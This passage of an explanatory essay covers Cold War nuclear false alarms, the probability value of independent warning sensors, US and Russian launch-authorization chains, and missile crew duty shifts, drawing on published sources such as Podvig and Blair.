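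Brown found the episode reassuring because the design "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". Podvig (2006), a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, is less reassured in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*. He points out that the test data could quite possibly have entered both the satellite and the radar channels, giving the officers two sources that agreed but were both wrong. He adds that the Soviet warning system had accidents of the same kind.

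NORAD responded by moving its tests to a separate building with its own computers. The facility cost $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

### June 1980: random twos

The next failure was in the equipment that carried NORAD's conclusions to the other command posts. NORAD continuously sent them a message to prove that the lines were open. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

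The first sign came on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, according to a memo from Brown released by the National Security Archive. At nearly the same time, the Pentagon's alternate command center showed 9,000. The numbers vanished so quickly that nobody raised an alert, but NORAD's technicians began investigating.

On 3 June the false numbers lasted longer. Podvig used declassified papers to reconstruct the night in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. The papers differ on some details, and the times below follow his reconstruction.

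| Time, 3 June | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Strategic Air Command: 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 eighteen seconds later | By the senators' account, officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 2:27 | | Strategic Air Command sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | Strategic Air Command: display cleared | NORAD reported "all clear"; the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard |
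| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 2:37–2:40 | Pentagon: 200 missiles from submarines; soon afterwards, 220 land-based missiles that had already landed | The Pentagon's duty officer convened a missile display conference; NORAD assessed the information as false |
| 2:49–2:51 | | The duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference; an airborne command post in the Pacific took off |
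| 2:54–2:58 | | NORAD formally answered "no"; the conference and the bomber alert ended |

Hart and Goldwater learned from Air Force staff that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The officers had good reason to doubt the data, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and displays at different posts showed different attacks. A NORAD talking paper, National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, confirms that no sensor had detected anything. The display of 220 missiles that had "already impacted" must have been especially easy to doubt in the Pentagon, which was undamaged.

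The incident still lasted 33 minutes. The senators say the threat assessment conference was meant to end the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls this explanation "way too generous". He asks why the duty officer moved to a higher level of alert, which sent an aircraft into the air, if everybody already knew the data were false. He answers that the officers had checklists to work through, and these did not cover a machine that nobody trusted or understood.

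Strategic Air Command's rules left its duty officer even less room for judgment. The officer gave the order to alert the bombers, but had instructions to do so at any indication of an attack.

Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the error, and it recurred. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing false numbers. The conference ended within minutes this time, but the bomber alert continued for another 13 minutes.

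Starting the engines was a reversible step, and the senators defend it as prudent because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape. They conclude that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war and that "the total system worked properly". GAO, however, told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be true, because many more steps, all under the control of senior leaders, lay between the running engines and an attack, but the early steps happened quickly and on very weak evidence.

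Brown warned Carter that an unrelated fault might someday cause another false alert, and that the country would have to rely on the people who read the data. The National Security Archive also quotes Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, on a false alarm. In his account, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when the aide called again to say that other systems showed no launches. The archive dates the incident to November 1979, while Podvig connects it with June 1980.

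The repairs after June 1980 added automation and improved procedures. NORAD stopped using an attack message to test its lines. It added software that checked outgoing messages against the input data. It also added a display that showed its officers what it was sending to others, which they had been unable to see before. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

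### September 1983: Petrov's telephone call

The sensors were at fault in the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a warning bunker south of Moscow when the satellites reported first one American missile and eventually five (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds into a satellite's sensor, and the software mistook the glare for rocket exhaust.

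Petrov decided that the alarm was false and told his superiors so. An attack with five missiles made no sense to him, because an American first strike would have needed hundreds. He also distrusted the satellites. The ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. He had more reason than most officers to doubt the equipment. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time adjusting the warning system's programs. The Soviet Union had put the system into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

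In a 2022 post on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig does not doubt Petrov's own account but disputes the popular conclusion that Petrov saved the world. Petrov did not decide how to respond. Once the computer classified the signal as a launch, it automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command. At least three levels of assessment lay above his bunker: the command centers of the early-warning army, the air defense forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognized the mistake.

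Even if none had, he argues, the most drastic step the General Staff could have taken was to issue the preliminary command. The Soviet Union planned to retaliate after riding out an attack. In the 1980s it began preparing to launch while an attack was under way. Under either plan, it would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own soil rather than launch on satellite data alone.

The strength of this argument depends on what Soviet policy was, and the open sources disagree. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* names launch on warning as the main option in Soviet doctrine. But it also describes radar confirmation as a normal condition for the signal that unlocked a launch order, and in 1983 there were no missiles for the radars to detect. Under either policy, a launch would have required several more failures even if Petrov had misjudged the alarm.

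Podvig still thinks Petrov deserves the praise. The designers were proud that computers rather than people made the assessment, so it took courage to ring headquarters and insist that the computer was wrong. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had kept silent or confirmed the attack, and Petrov didn't either. A colonel's confirmation would have made it harder for the officers above him to reject the false alarm.

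### Why a second sensor is worth more than a second screen

The meaning of an alarm depends strongly on other evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand.

Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, we would expect one attack and 1,000 days with a false alarm. Nearly all the alarms are therefore false. When the sensor sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 0.1 percent, even though the sensor catches 99 attacks out of 100. In symbols, if *p* is the daily chance of an attack, *d* the chance of detecting one and *f* the chance of a false alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is

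*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A second sensor that is just as good, and fails for entirely separate reasons, would also give a false alarm on about one of the 1,000 days when the first one does. Over the million days, both sensors would sound together about twice, once by mistake and once because of an attack, so a double alarm would have about a 50 percent chance of being real.

The result is very different if the two sensors share a weakness. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both use the same software, there will be about 500 false double alarms for every real one. The chance of an attack when both sensors report one is then only about 0.2 percent.

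| Evidence | False cases in a million days | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor sounds | 1,000 | About 0.1% |
| A second screen shows the same sensor's data | 1,000 | About 0.1% |
| A second sensor sounds, but repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 500 | About 0.2% |
| A second sensor sounds, but repeats one in 100 of the first one's false alarms | 10 | About 9% |
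| A fully independent second sensor sounds | 1 | About 50% |
| One sensor sounds while an independent second sensor stays silent | 999 | About 0.001% |

A second alarm from an independent sensor multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, because the sensor is 990 times as likely to sound during an attack as on an ordinary day. If the two sensors share half their false alarms, the second alarm only doubles the odds. A second screen showing the same data doesn't change the odds, no matter how many officers look at it. If the sensors share even one false alarm in 100, a double alarm is real about 9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for independent sensors.

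American designers insist on detecting an attack by two different physical effects, the heat of a missile's motors and its radar reflection, because sunlight, for example, can fool a heat sensor without affecting a radar. They call this dual phenomenology. But a mistake in a computer that handles both kinds of data can defeat this safeguard, as Podvig feared in the case of the 1979 test. Coverage also has gaps. Under Strategic Command's manual, a sensor system gets the best rating, green, if it covers at least 75 percent of its assigned area, so there may be only one kind of evidence for some launches.

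In June 1980 Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and its alternate center each had a screen showing NORAD's numbers. One faulty chip was corrupting all the screens, so the extra ones added no evidence of an attack, but it corrupted them differently, which helped expose the fault. The satellites and radars had detected no attack, which was stronger evidence and in the example would cut the chance of a real attack by a factor of about 100. At the time, though, only the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to the command posts. Data from the other radars went through NORAD, so the other posts could not check those data for themselves.

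The calculation also shows why a false alarm would be more dangerous in a crisis. If the chance of an attack that day were one in a thousand instead of one in a million, a single alarm would have about a 50% chance of being real. Officers would be right to take it more seriously, even though the equipment would be no more reliable. Scott Sagan argues that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

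False alarms are also more frequent in practice than the example assumes, at least those that involved senior commanders. The command posts held four threat assessment conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980, or one every four and a half months, and none concerned an attack. One of them, on 3 October 1979, began when a West Coast radar detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit and the system misidentified it. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom 1979), a memo by Brzezinski's military assistant, records that the radar reported "with high confidence" a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The rules technically required the duty officer to call Brzezinski, Brown and the country's top general. The officers on duty considered calling but decided not to.

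People can also lose their independence. Officers who assess an attack have a reason to believe the worst if they are also responsible for keeping the bombers safe. Hart and Goldwater wanted the Pentagon to keep the two jobs under separate commands, partly because both would have to be done at a moment of "incredible tension and pressure". They also warned that officers busy looking for a computer fault might fail to recognize a real attack that began with stray data.

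### Where further automation would be most dangerous

In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) argues that we should worry about automation at the point where someone assesses the warning data and, in Russia, also in the decision to issue the preliminary command. Both steps are already automated, and making them automatic could be a real problem. Public anxiety usually centers on the last step, in which a computer fires the missiles, but Podvig thinks this is misplaced. If an officer has orders to send the launch command when a red light comes on, and always obeys, he argues, it makes little difference whether the officer or the light's own signal triggers the launch.

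One reason, according to Podvig's earlier work, is that false or misread warnings are the hardest accidents to recognize. Designers can protect a system against an unauthorized launch because a rogue crew has to do things that would not happen in an ordinary launch, and equipment can check for them. A false warning has no such sign, because the sensors report an attack, the conferences begin and the leaders receive their options exactly as they would if the missiles were real. If nobody catches the error during the assessment, everyone further along the chain may do their job perfectly and still cause a disaster.

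The officers who caught the errors of 1979 to 1983 used knowledge that was not built into the warning equipment. Depending on the case, they knew that a war was unlikely to begin with five missiles, that a new satellite system had been rushed into service, or that the Pentagon was still standing. An engineer could write rules for any of these cases afterwards. Rules for the next error are harder to write because it may be as unexpected as the simulation on the live screens or the random twos in the missile counts.

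Automated checks can catch some errors faster than people can. In 1980, a simple program that compared NORAD's messages with the sensor data would have found at once that they did not match, whereas people took half an hour to resolve the matter. NORAD later installed checks of this kind, and they made the system safer. But these programs only alert an officer to a contradiction. A program that resolved the contradiction itself and sent its conclusion up the chain of command would remove the officer's opportunity to question that conclusion.

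It might also leave that person with nothing to check. The false numbers of 1980 were at least crude, and officers could compare them with the raw data or call NORAD. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces asks readers to imagine a polished assessment from an AI program in place of those numbers. Calling NORAD would not help much if the officers there did not know how the program had reached its answer.

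## How a launch order is authorized, sent and carried out

A leader who decides to strike, whether or not in response to a warning, cannot fire the missiles personally and must send an order to distant crews. The crews need to be able to confirm that the order is genuine and to launch the missiles. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, a survey of the nine nuclear-armed countries, distinguish two kinds of code that serve these purposes. Authenticating codes show that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, and enabling codes unlock the missiles and warheads.

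The legal authority to launch and the physical ability to do so belong to different people. An American president may order a strike but relies on missile officers to turn the launch keys. Those officers may not turn the keys without an order, and they do not have the code to unlock the missile.

### From the president to the Pentagon

Planners at U.S. Strategic Command prepare the president's options long before a crisis, and lawyers check them against the law of armed conflict. A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase containing the list of options, known as the "black book". President Carter complained that the book was too dense, so officials simplified it. A former aide compared the result to a "Denny's breakfast menu", according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025). The president can also ask for a new option. Planners can design a strike with a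 few weapons fairly quickly, but a crisis would not leave time to design one with hundreds, partly because lawyers have to review new plans too.

When the president wants to discuss these options, the officer in charge of the Pentagon's command center convenes a nuclear decision conference. The president does not have to consult anyone and can order a launch even if every adviser objects. This power rests mostly on tradition, which the National Security Council first wrote down in 1948.

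To give the order, the president proves his identity with a code from a plastic card nicknamed the "biscuit". The card serves only to identify him, although many people believe that presidents carry the launch codes. The card is easy to lose. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card still in them, and the FBI recovered it from a trash can.

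Authentication confirms the source of an order, but not whether the warning was correct or the order lawful. As the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2020) describes the rule, American forces should carry out an order once someone has certified that it came from the president, unless the officers involved object that it violates the law of armed conflict.

Sources disagree about whether the secretary of defense also has to act. Lewis and Tertrais cite the Pentagon official Brian McKeon, who told Congress in 2017 that a launch order runs from the president through the secretary to Strategic Command. William Perry, a former secretary, says the order can go straight to the commanders and that the secretary has no authority to stop it. Perry's version fits better with the president's sole authority. If he is right, the secretary may hear the order and argue against it, but the order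 does not require the secretary's consent.

### From the Pentagon to the missile

The command center's staff turn the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the number of the strike plan, the time of launch, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle estimates that the staff could send it within a minute of hearing the president's order, and that crews would receive it seconds later. Strategic Command's center in Nebraska can also send such messages, and aircraft can take over if an attack destroys the centers on the ground. People start the transmission, and machines encrypt the message and carry it over the network.

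At a Minuteman launch control center, the two officers on duty take a sealed card from a locked safe and compare its codes with those in the message. If the codes match, the officers enter the plan number, which assigns targets, and use the unlock codes to enable the missiles. An Air Force officer quoted in Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* compares enabling a missile to cocking a pistol.

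Both crew members must then act together to launch. During the Cold War, the two launch switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. Wiese describes a key and three other switches that the crew must turn at the same time. When the Air Force demonstrated the procedure to journalists in February 2025, the officers confirmed each checklist item aloud and worked the switches in unison with both hands, Stars and Stripes (2025) reported.

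This is the most familiar form of the two-person rule, but Lewis and Tertrais note that the term also covers other arrangements. A country may require an official to verify a superior's order, or run separate chains of command for launchers and warheads. The Soviet Union at first kept its warheads in storage under a separate organization, whose staff would have had to bring them out and fit them to the missiles. In the second half of the 1960s, once it had missiles ready in silos, it gave their crews custody of the armed weapons.

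A correct key turn by a Minuteman crew sends a "launch vote" to any number of the squadron's 50 missiles, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *Silent Sentinels*. The missiles need two votes from different crews to launch. The second usually comes from another of the squadron's five launch control centers, but it can also come from an aircraft. If the crew at one center tries to block an authorized launch, crews at the other centers can override it.

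After the second vote, the launch requires no further human action. Gas generators push the silo doors open and the missiles lift off, perhaps as little as two minutes after the crews received the order. Nobody can recall or disarm them in flight.

Submarines take longer, about 15 minutes. The captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the launch key. The procedure reportedly needs four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer.

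### What the second vote protects against

The voting rule serves both halves of the always/never dilemma, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in a war each of a squadron's five crews has an 80 percent chance of surviving, receiving the order and voting. Suppose also that each has a 1 percent chance of trying to launch without an order, which is absurdly high but makes the arithmetic easy. If the crews act independently and the missiles need *k* votes, the chance of getting them is the sum, from *i* = *k* to 5, of

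C(5, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(5 − *i*),

where *p* is the chance that one crew votes and C(5, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* crews out of five.

| Votes needed | Chance that a valid order succeeds | Chance that enough crews go rogue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 32.8% | One in 10 billion |

Requiring a second vote lowers reliability by less than one percentage point and makes a rogue launch 50 times less likely. Requiring all five would make a rogue launch almost impossible, but a valid order would fail two times out of three. In reality, a rogue crew would also lack the unlock codes, so the votes are only one of several barriers.

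The same rule limits the effect of refusals. Knight-Boyle notes that a launch would go ahead even if six of a squadron's ten officers refused, since two complete crews could remain. Four refusals would be enough to stop the squadron's own crews from launching, but only if each came from a different crew. Even then, an aircraft might supply the missing vote.

The benefit of a second vote depends on the crews being independent, but they are not independent when the order is genuine, because every crew receives the same message and checks it against matching codes. Five crews can confirm that the order is authentic, but they add no evidence that an attack is under way.

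### Kazbek and its three briefcases

Russia appears to require a second person at the top of the chain. The Kazbek system connects the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, who each have a portable terminal called Cheget. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) explains that Cheget connects to Kazbek through Kavkaz, a network the three leaders use to confer.

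BusinessLIVE (2022) reported that in 2019 Russian television showed what it said was one of the briefcases, with a white "launch" button and a red "cancel" button. According to the reconstruction in *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the leader's order goes to the General Staff's central command post, which issues the launch order to the forces, so the "launch" button would not itself fire missiles.

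No public document settles how many leaders must agree. Ryabikhin writes that permission takes effect when codes arrive from at least two terminals. War on the Rocks says most reporting supports this, and infers from Russia's declared policy that one of the two must be the president's. But in his late-1990s paper *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, Blair wrote that permission came from any one of the three. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) finds no reliable information about who has to join the call, though he thinks a Soviet leader almost certainly could not order a launch alone.

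The attempted coup of August 1991 tested the arrangement. At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August, the plotters cut off communications at Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday residence, where three officers were on duty with his terminal. The next day, the General Staff had the officers and the terminal flown back to Moscow. Tsypkin writes that operators there also deactivated the terminals of the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, both of whom supported the coup.

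Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, the officer in charge of the president's link to the nuclear forces, later testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the entire command system. Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the Soviet commission for military industry, said that the General Staff could still have retaliated without the president. They may both have been right if Boldyrev was describing the normal route for an order and Maslyukov a reserve route for use after an attack. Blair adds that the General Staff physically holds the unlock and launch codes, so the politicians' control depends partly on officers choosing to respect it.

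### What the preliminary command changes

In peacetime, Podvig writes, Russian forces are "physically incapable of executing a launch order". If someone at the General Staff tried to send one, the equipment would not pass it on. The preliminary command, which the national leadership must authorize, connects the parts of the network and opens several channels through which a launch order could travel.

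A post by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) adds that the command makes a launch possible, "presumably by removing some safety locks". The sources agree more firmly on what the command does to the network than on whether it removes locks.

The command also gives at least one reserve command post permission to retaliate if the leadership stops communicating. Valery Yarynich, a Russian specialist on whose work Podvig relies, treated this permission and the technical command as separate. Podvig calls both the "preliminary command", so a leader who sends it may be preparing the equipment and delegating authority at the same time.

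However, it does not fire anything or tell crews to fire. The launch order is a separate act, with its own codes. Even after the explosions that Soviet procedure normally required before a launch, the leaders could have decided not to launch. Podvig writes that they might not have retaliated for a single explosion, which they could have taken for an accident.

Dividing the process this way gives leaders an option between launching and doing nothing during a warning. They can ensure that retaliation remains possible while they wait for better evidence. For this reason, Podvig thinks the threshold for issuing the command "is not prohibitively high". But a leader who issues it on weak evidence removes a barrier that is normally in place, and may also leave a conditional decision to officers in a bunker. Issuing the command is therefore a consequential step, because even though no missile moves,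 it brings weapons closer to use.

Podvig warns that the present procedure may differ from the Soviet one. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed "reliable data" about an incoming missile attack among the grounds for using nuclear weapons. That would allow a launch order to follow the "missile attack" signal even if there had been no explosions, although the doctrine may be meant mainly to keep an attacker uncertain.

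### Many channels and sometimes no crew

According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the launch order contains a unique code that proves it is authentic, a code for the chosen kind of strike, and release codes for the weapons. The General Staff sends it down the chain of command and over many backup channels at the same time, so that an attacker would have to cut all of them to stop it. Miasnikov writes in *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces* that orders to submarines go through the Navy's Main Staff. The Navy uses satellites and several radio bands, because jamming or damage that blocks one kind of signal may leave another intact. Command missiles, which broadcast the order in flight, are a further backup.

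How a launch order is carried out depends on the weapon. For land-based missiles, Blair describes two methods. The General Staff can send the codes to the crews, who then launch the missiles much as American crews would, or officers can press the launch button themselves at a command post near Moscow or one of several alternates, such as Chekhov or Penza. Blair calls the second method a "remote, robotic-like launch" that bypasses every commander and crew further down. He also describes a computer network that lets the General Staff aim all the silo missiles at the United States in 10 seconds.

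Several publications repeat the claim, but they are not independent of one another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes the same two methods in nearly the same words and lists Blair's paper among its sources. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, which also relies mainly on Blair, states that silo missiles can launch on a command missile's signal without the regimental crew. Remote launch is therefore a plausible and widely accepted feature of the 1990s system, but no official document confirms it.

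| Weapon | Who must act after a command post sends the order | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| American silo missile | Two officers in each of two launch control centers, or officers in a backup aircraft | Air Force descriptions |
| American submarine missile | Reportedly four people on board | Lewis and Tertrais, as cited by Knight-Boyle |
| Russian silo missile, codes sent to the crew | The launch crew | Blair |
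| Russian silo missile, launched remotely | Nobody near the silo | Blair and works that draw on him |
| Russian truck-mounted missile | Uncertain | Blair includes these in remote launch; *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* mentions only silos |
| Russian submarine missile | The submarine's crew | Blair, from Russian drills |
| Bomber of either country | The aircrew | Inference from how a bomber works |

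Russian submarine crews have shown that they can fire from the pier 9 to 15 minutes after receiving an order. Blair cites a CIA warning that some of them might also be able to launch without codes from the General Staff, so relying on a crew to fire a weapon may also give that crew more power to act alone.

Bombers are the furthest from remote launch because people have to load the weapons and then fly the aircraft to the point of release. Podvig finds no sign that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons on board.

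A Russian silo missile can therefore launch without further human action once someone presses the General Staff's button. People still make the decision, because leaders must first issue the preliminary command and the launch order. An American launch can also bypass the local crews, but officers on the backup aircraft take their place.

### What each person in the chain could catch

Removing the local crew probably saves little time. If American crews can launch within two minutes, a remote launch can be at most two minutes faster. The larger gain is certainty that the missile will launch even if its crew is dead, cut off or unwilling.

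The loss from removing people depends on what they would have known. A launch officer receives a plan number, a time and some codes, but not the satellite data or the legal reasoning behind the order. The officer can notice a garbled or forged message and can stop an intruder who has broken into the network higher up the chain of command. A false warning or an unlawful order is much harder to recognize from a launch control center. The people who could recognize one are mostly in the command posts and on the call with the president.

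Officers would have time to ask questions if the president called without warning and asked for a strike. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would first have asked his own staff, "Why am I being awakened by the president asking about nuclear weapons?" and then asked the president for more information. Officers also have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order.

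These checks rely on people, because no lock or code enforces them. The Congressional Research Service writes that the president's military advisers "are then required to transmit and implement" the order. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behavior, told officers to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. Schlesinger had improvised a role for a second person where the chain of command had none, and nobody found out whether the officers would have complied.

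The American system favors speed over debate, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues that in the vast majority of situations there would be time to involve more decision-makers, especially if the United States were considering a first strike. Dumbacher, of the Council on Foreign Relations, observes that earlier reforms aimed to prevent unauthorized launches, whereas current proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike. Launch votes and unlock codes would not stop an unwise strike ordered by the president, because the order would be authorized.

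Adding a required signature would slow a response to a real attack and give an enemy another person to kill or cut off. In the early 1980s, Soviet planners considered involving fewer people instead, because they feared that American missiles based in West Germany could destroy the leadership within minutes. Blair reports that they developed and tested a link that would have let the top political leaders launch some of the land-based missiles by pushbutton, without the General Staff. It would have saved a few minutes by bypassing the officers best placed to check a leader's order against data from the warning system.

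## Why crews still stand duty shifts

Russia can probably launch its silo missiles without the crews nearest to them, and the United States can launch its own from an aircraft. Both countries still keep officers on watch at their missile posts around the clock. Each crew stands a duty shift, a fixed period of continuous watch, and most shifts pass without incident. Commanders and analysts give several reasons for keeping crews, but computers could already do some of the crews' work.

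### Two officers for 24 hours

An American missile crew is two officers who stand a 24-hour shift called an alert. They drive out from the base, take over from the previous crew and go down to the launch control center. The enlisted staff they command work in the building above it, the missile alert facility.

The officers spend most of a normal shift reading status reports, reporting faults to the maintenance center and keeping track of the teams that visit the silos. One officer can sleep while the other watches the console. Throughout the 24-hour shift, they must be ready to check a launch order and carry it out within minutes.

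In 2016 Air Force Global Strike Command put the crew force at about 200 officers for each missile wing. A wing has 15 launch control centers, so it needs 30 officers on watch every day. In a 30-day month, the average officer therefore stands

15 × 2 × 30 ÷ 200 = 4.5 shifts.

That makes 108 hours on watch, compared with about 170 hours a month in an ordinary full-time job. But the 108 hours do not include driving, training, exams or catching up on sleep. The average also covers the instructors, evaluators and flight commanders, who at the time came from the same pool of young officers. If leave and other duties kept a quarter of the 200 off the roster, the rest would each stand six shifts a month. John Noonan, the former Warren officer, stood 300 shifts. If he served the usual four years, he averaged just over six a month.

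Across the three wings, 90 officers are on watch at any moment, out of a crew force of about 600. The 24 launch centers planned for Sentinel would need only 48 on watch. At the same ratio, a crew force of about 320 would be enough.

### The 72-hour experiment

Before Sentinel, the Air Force tried to save effort by changing the shifts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing a Tradition* describes a plan by Major General Thomas Deppe, then in charge of the land-based missile force, to send out three officers together for 72 hours. They would take turns, with two running the launch control center while the third stayed in the building above. Officials hoped for more predictable schedules, less driving, and more time for the officers to spend with their enlisted staff. The Air Force planned to test the arrangement for three months.

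The Air Force introduced 72-hour shifts in 2007 but later returned every Minuteman wing to 24-hour shifts with two officers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Shift Model for Missileers* reports how Major General Roger Burg, a later commander of the force, explained the reversal. The longer shifts had cut travel by almost two million miles and fuel costs by nearly half, but they had not saved the expected manpower and had strained training and evaluation. Burg also said that crews needed a level of alertness that was hard to sustain for 72 hours without more people.

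A rough calculation with the 2016 numbers suggests why the savings did not appear.

| Per wing, over 30 days | Two officers, 24 hours | Three officers, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Crew changes at each center | 30 | 10 |
| Officers in the field at any moment | 30 | 45 |
| Hours on watch per officer | 108 | 108 |
| Days in the field per officer | 4.5 | 6.75 |

The longer shifts did not reduce the hours of watch, because each center still needed two people at all times. They reduced the number of drives, but each officer spent 50 percent more days in the field. Officers cannot train at the base on those days, which fits Burg's complaint.

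### Boredom, exams and cheating

At six shifts a month, Noonan's three or four lost contacts work out to about one every 12 to 17 months. Crews have to stay alert for faults they rarely see and for a launch order that has never come.

Commanders cannot judge officers by how they handle a real launch order, so they rely on tests. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom had shared answers to a monthly proficiency exam. It suspended 92 officers, about half of the base's crew force, for cheating or for knowing about it and keeping quiet. In March the Air Force removed nine commanders at the base.

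The suspensions also increased the load on everyone else. If a wing of 200 officers loses 92, the rest go from an average of 4.5 shifts a month to more than eight.

The cheating made the exam scores useless as evidence of competence, although it does not prove that any officer would mishandle a missile, and many of the officers may have known the material well. The silence of so many colleagues was more worrying for nuclear security, because the two-person rule depends on each officer being willing to stop or report the other. At Malmstrom, a large group of officers under the same pressure had failed to do that, at least when the offense was cheating on a test.

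Two years later, Brigadier General Fred Stoss, the director of operations at Air Force Global Strike Command, criticized the "make or break exams three times a month". He said that overly strict rules had become a substitute for experienced leaders. For nearly 50 years, almost every crew member had been an officer on a first assignment. The Air Force kept these officers on missile duty for four years and then forced many of them into other careers, so squadrons had hardly anyone between the lieutenants and the senior commanders. The Air Force had recently switched to two three-year tours and now planned to recruit fewer missile officers and keep them in the field. These changes addressed the lack of experience but not the boredom of quiet nights underground.

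### Combat duty in Russia

The Russian term for this kind of watch is "combat duty", which the Defense Ministry calls the highest form of maintaining combat readiness, according to a notice that rvsn.info (2026) carried in its newspaper for missile veterans. A history article in the same issue describes units that did not yet meet this standard. The first three Soviet units with R-5M missiles became ready for use in August 1958, but their warheads and fuel were not at the launch sites, and the troops lived some distance away. The units needed two days to prepare, mainly because the warheads had to come from arsenals.

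Duty shifts began as a way to launch quickly. If a country wants to fire within minutes and its missiles need a crew, the crew has to be there before the order arrives. Combat duty therefore meant keeping complete weapons and their crews in place all the time. Remote launch weakens this reason for duty shifts, because equipment at the silo can respond just as fast as a crew.

According to Ryabikhin, four identical shifts rotate at the Rocket Forces' central command post, which also has an information unit and groups of analysts. Each shift is therefore on watch for an average of 42 hours a week. He counts almost 6,000 officers on duty at posts across the force, but that figure dates from 2019 and may include officers who are not on watch at the same time. If all of them are on watch at once, and if every post rotates four shifts, Russia needs about 24,000 officers for this duty alone.

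New lieutenants have to pass exams in tactical, specialist and technical subjects before they join a shift. At the missile divisions in Novosibirsk and near Barnaul, the best candidates received the keys to an apartment. Lieutenant Kirill Syutkin, who stood his first watch at Novosibirsk in 2025, spoke of pride, excitement and an enormous sense of responsibility.

Sergey Karakayev, the commander of the Rocket Forces, also stresses responsibility. In an anniversary greeting on rvsn.info (2024), he credited his troops with high professional skill and a sense of "special personal responsibility" for nuclear weapons. He wrote that these qualities help them master modern weapons, stand combat duty well and remain ready to carry out tasks of special state importance immediately. He also mentioned continuing work on the combat control system and new mobile command posts. TASS's *Russian Strategic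 Missile Forces fully ready to perform missions* quotes him on a "special regime of continuous combat duty" and on the reliability of the control system.

Karakayev evidently sees automation and duty shifts as compatible. Nikolai Solovtsov, an earlier commander of the force, also combined the two. In 2008, he described an upgraded control system that monitored individual missiles, received their reports, allowed automated retargeting and could deliver a launch order directly to the silos (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2008). Most of these capabilities were not new, and the crews had stayed on duty throughout.

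None of these statements presents the crew as a check on a mistaken order. Karakayev values responsibility because it makes people disciplined and ready to act at once, which serves the "always" side of the always/never dilemma. Dmitry Rogozin, then a Russian deputy prime minister, came closer to arguing that people should keep the decision itself. The Moscow Times' *Russian Deputy Prime Minister Rogozin Fears Robot-Launched Nuclear Strike* (2016) reports that he told students that year he feared "man might give up the right to strike back to a machine". But Rogozin did not command the missile forces, and his remark does not show how they planned their shifts.

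### Which jobs need a person

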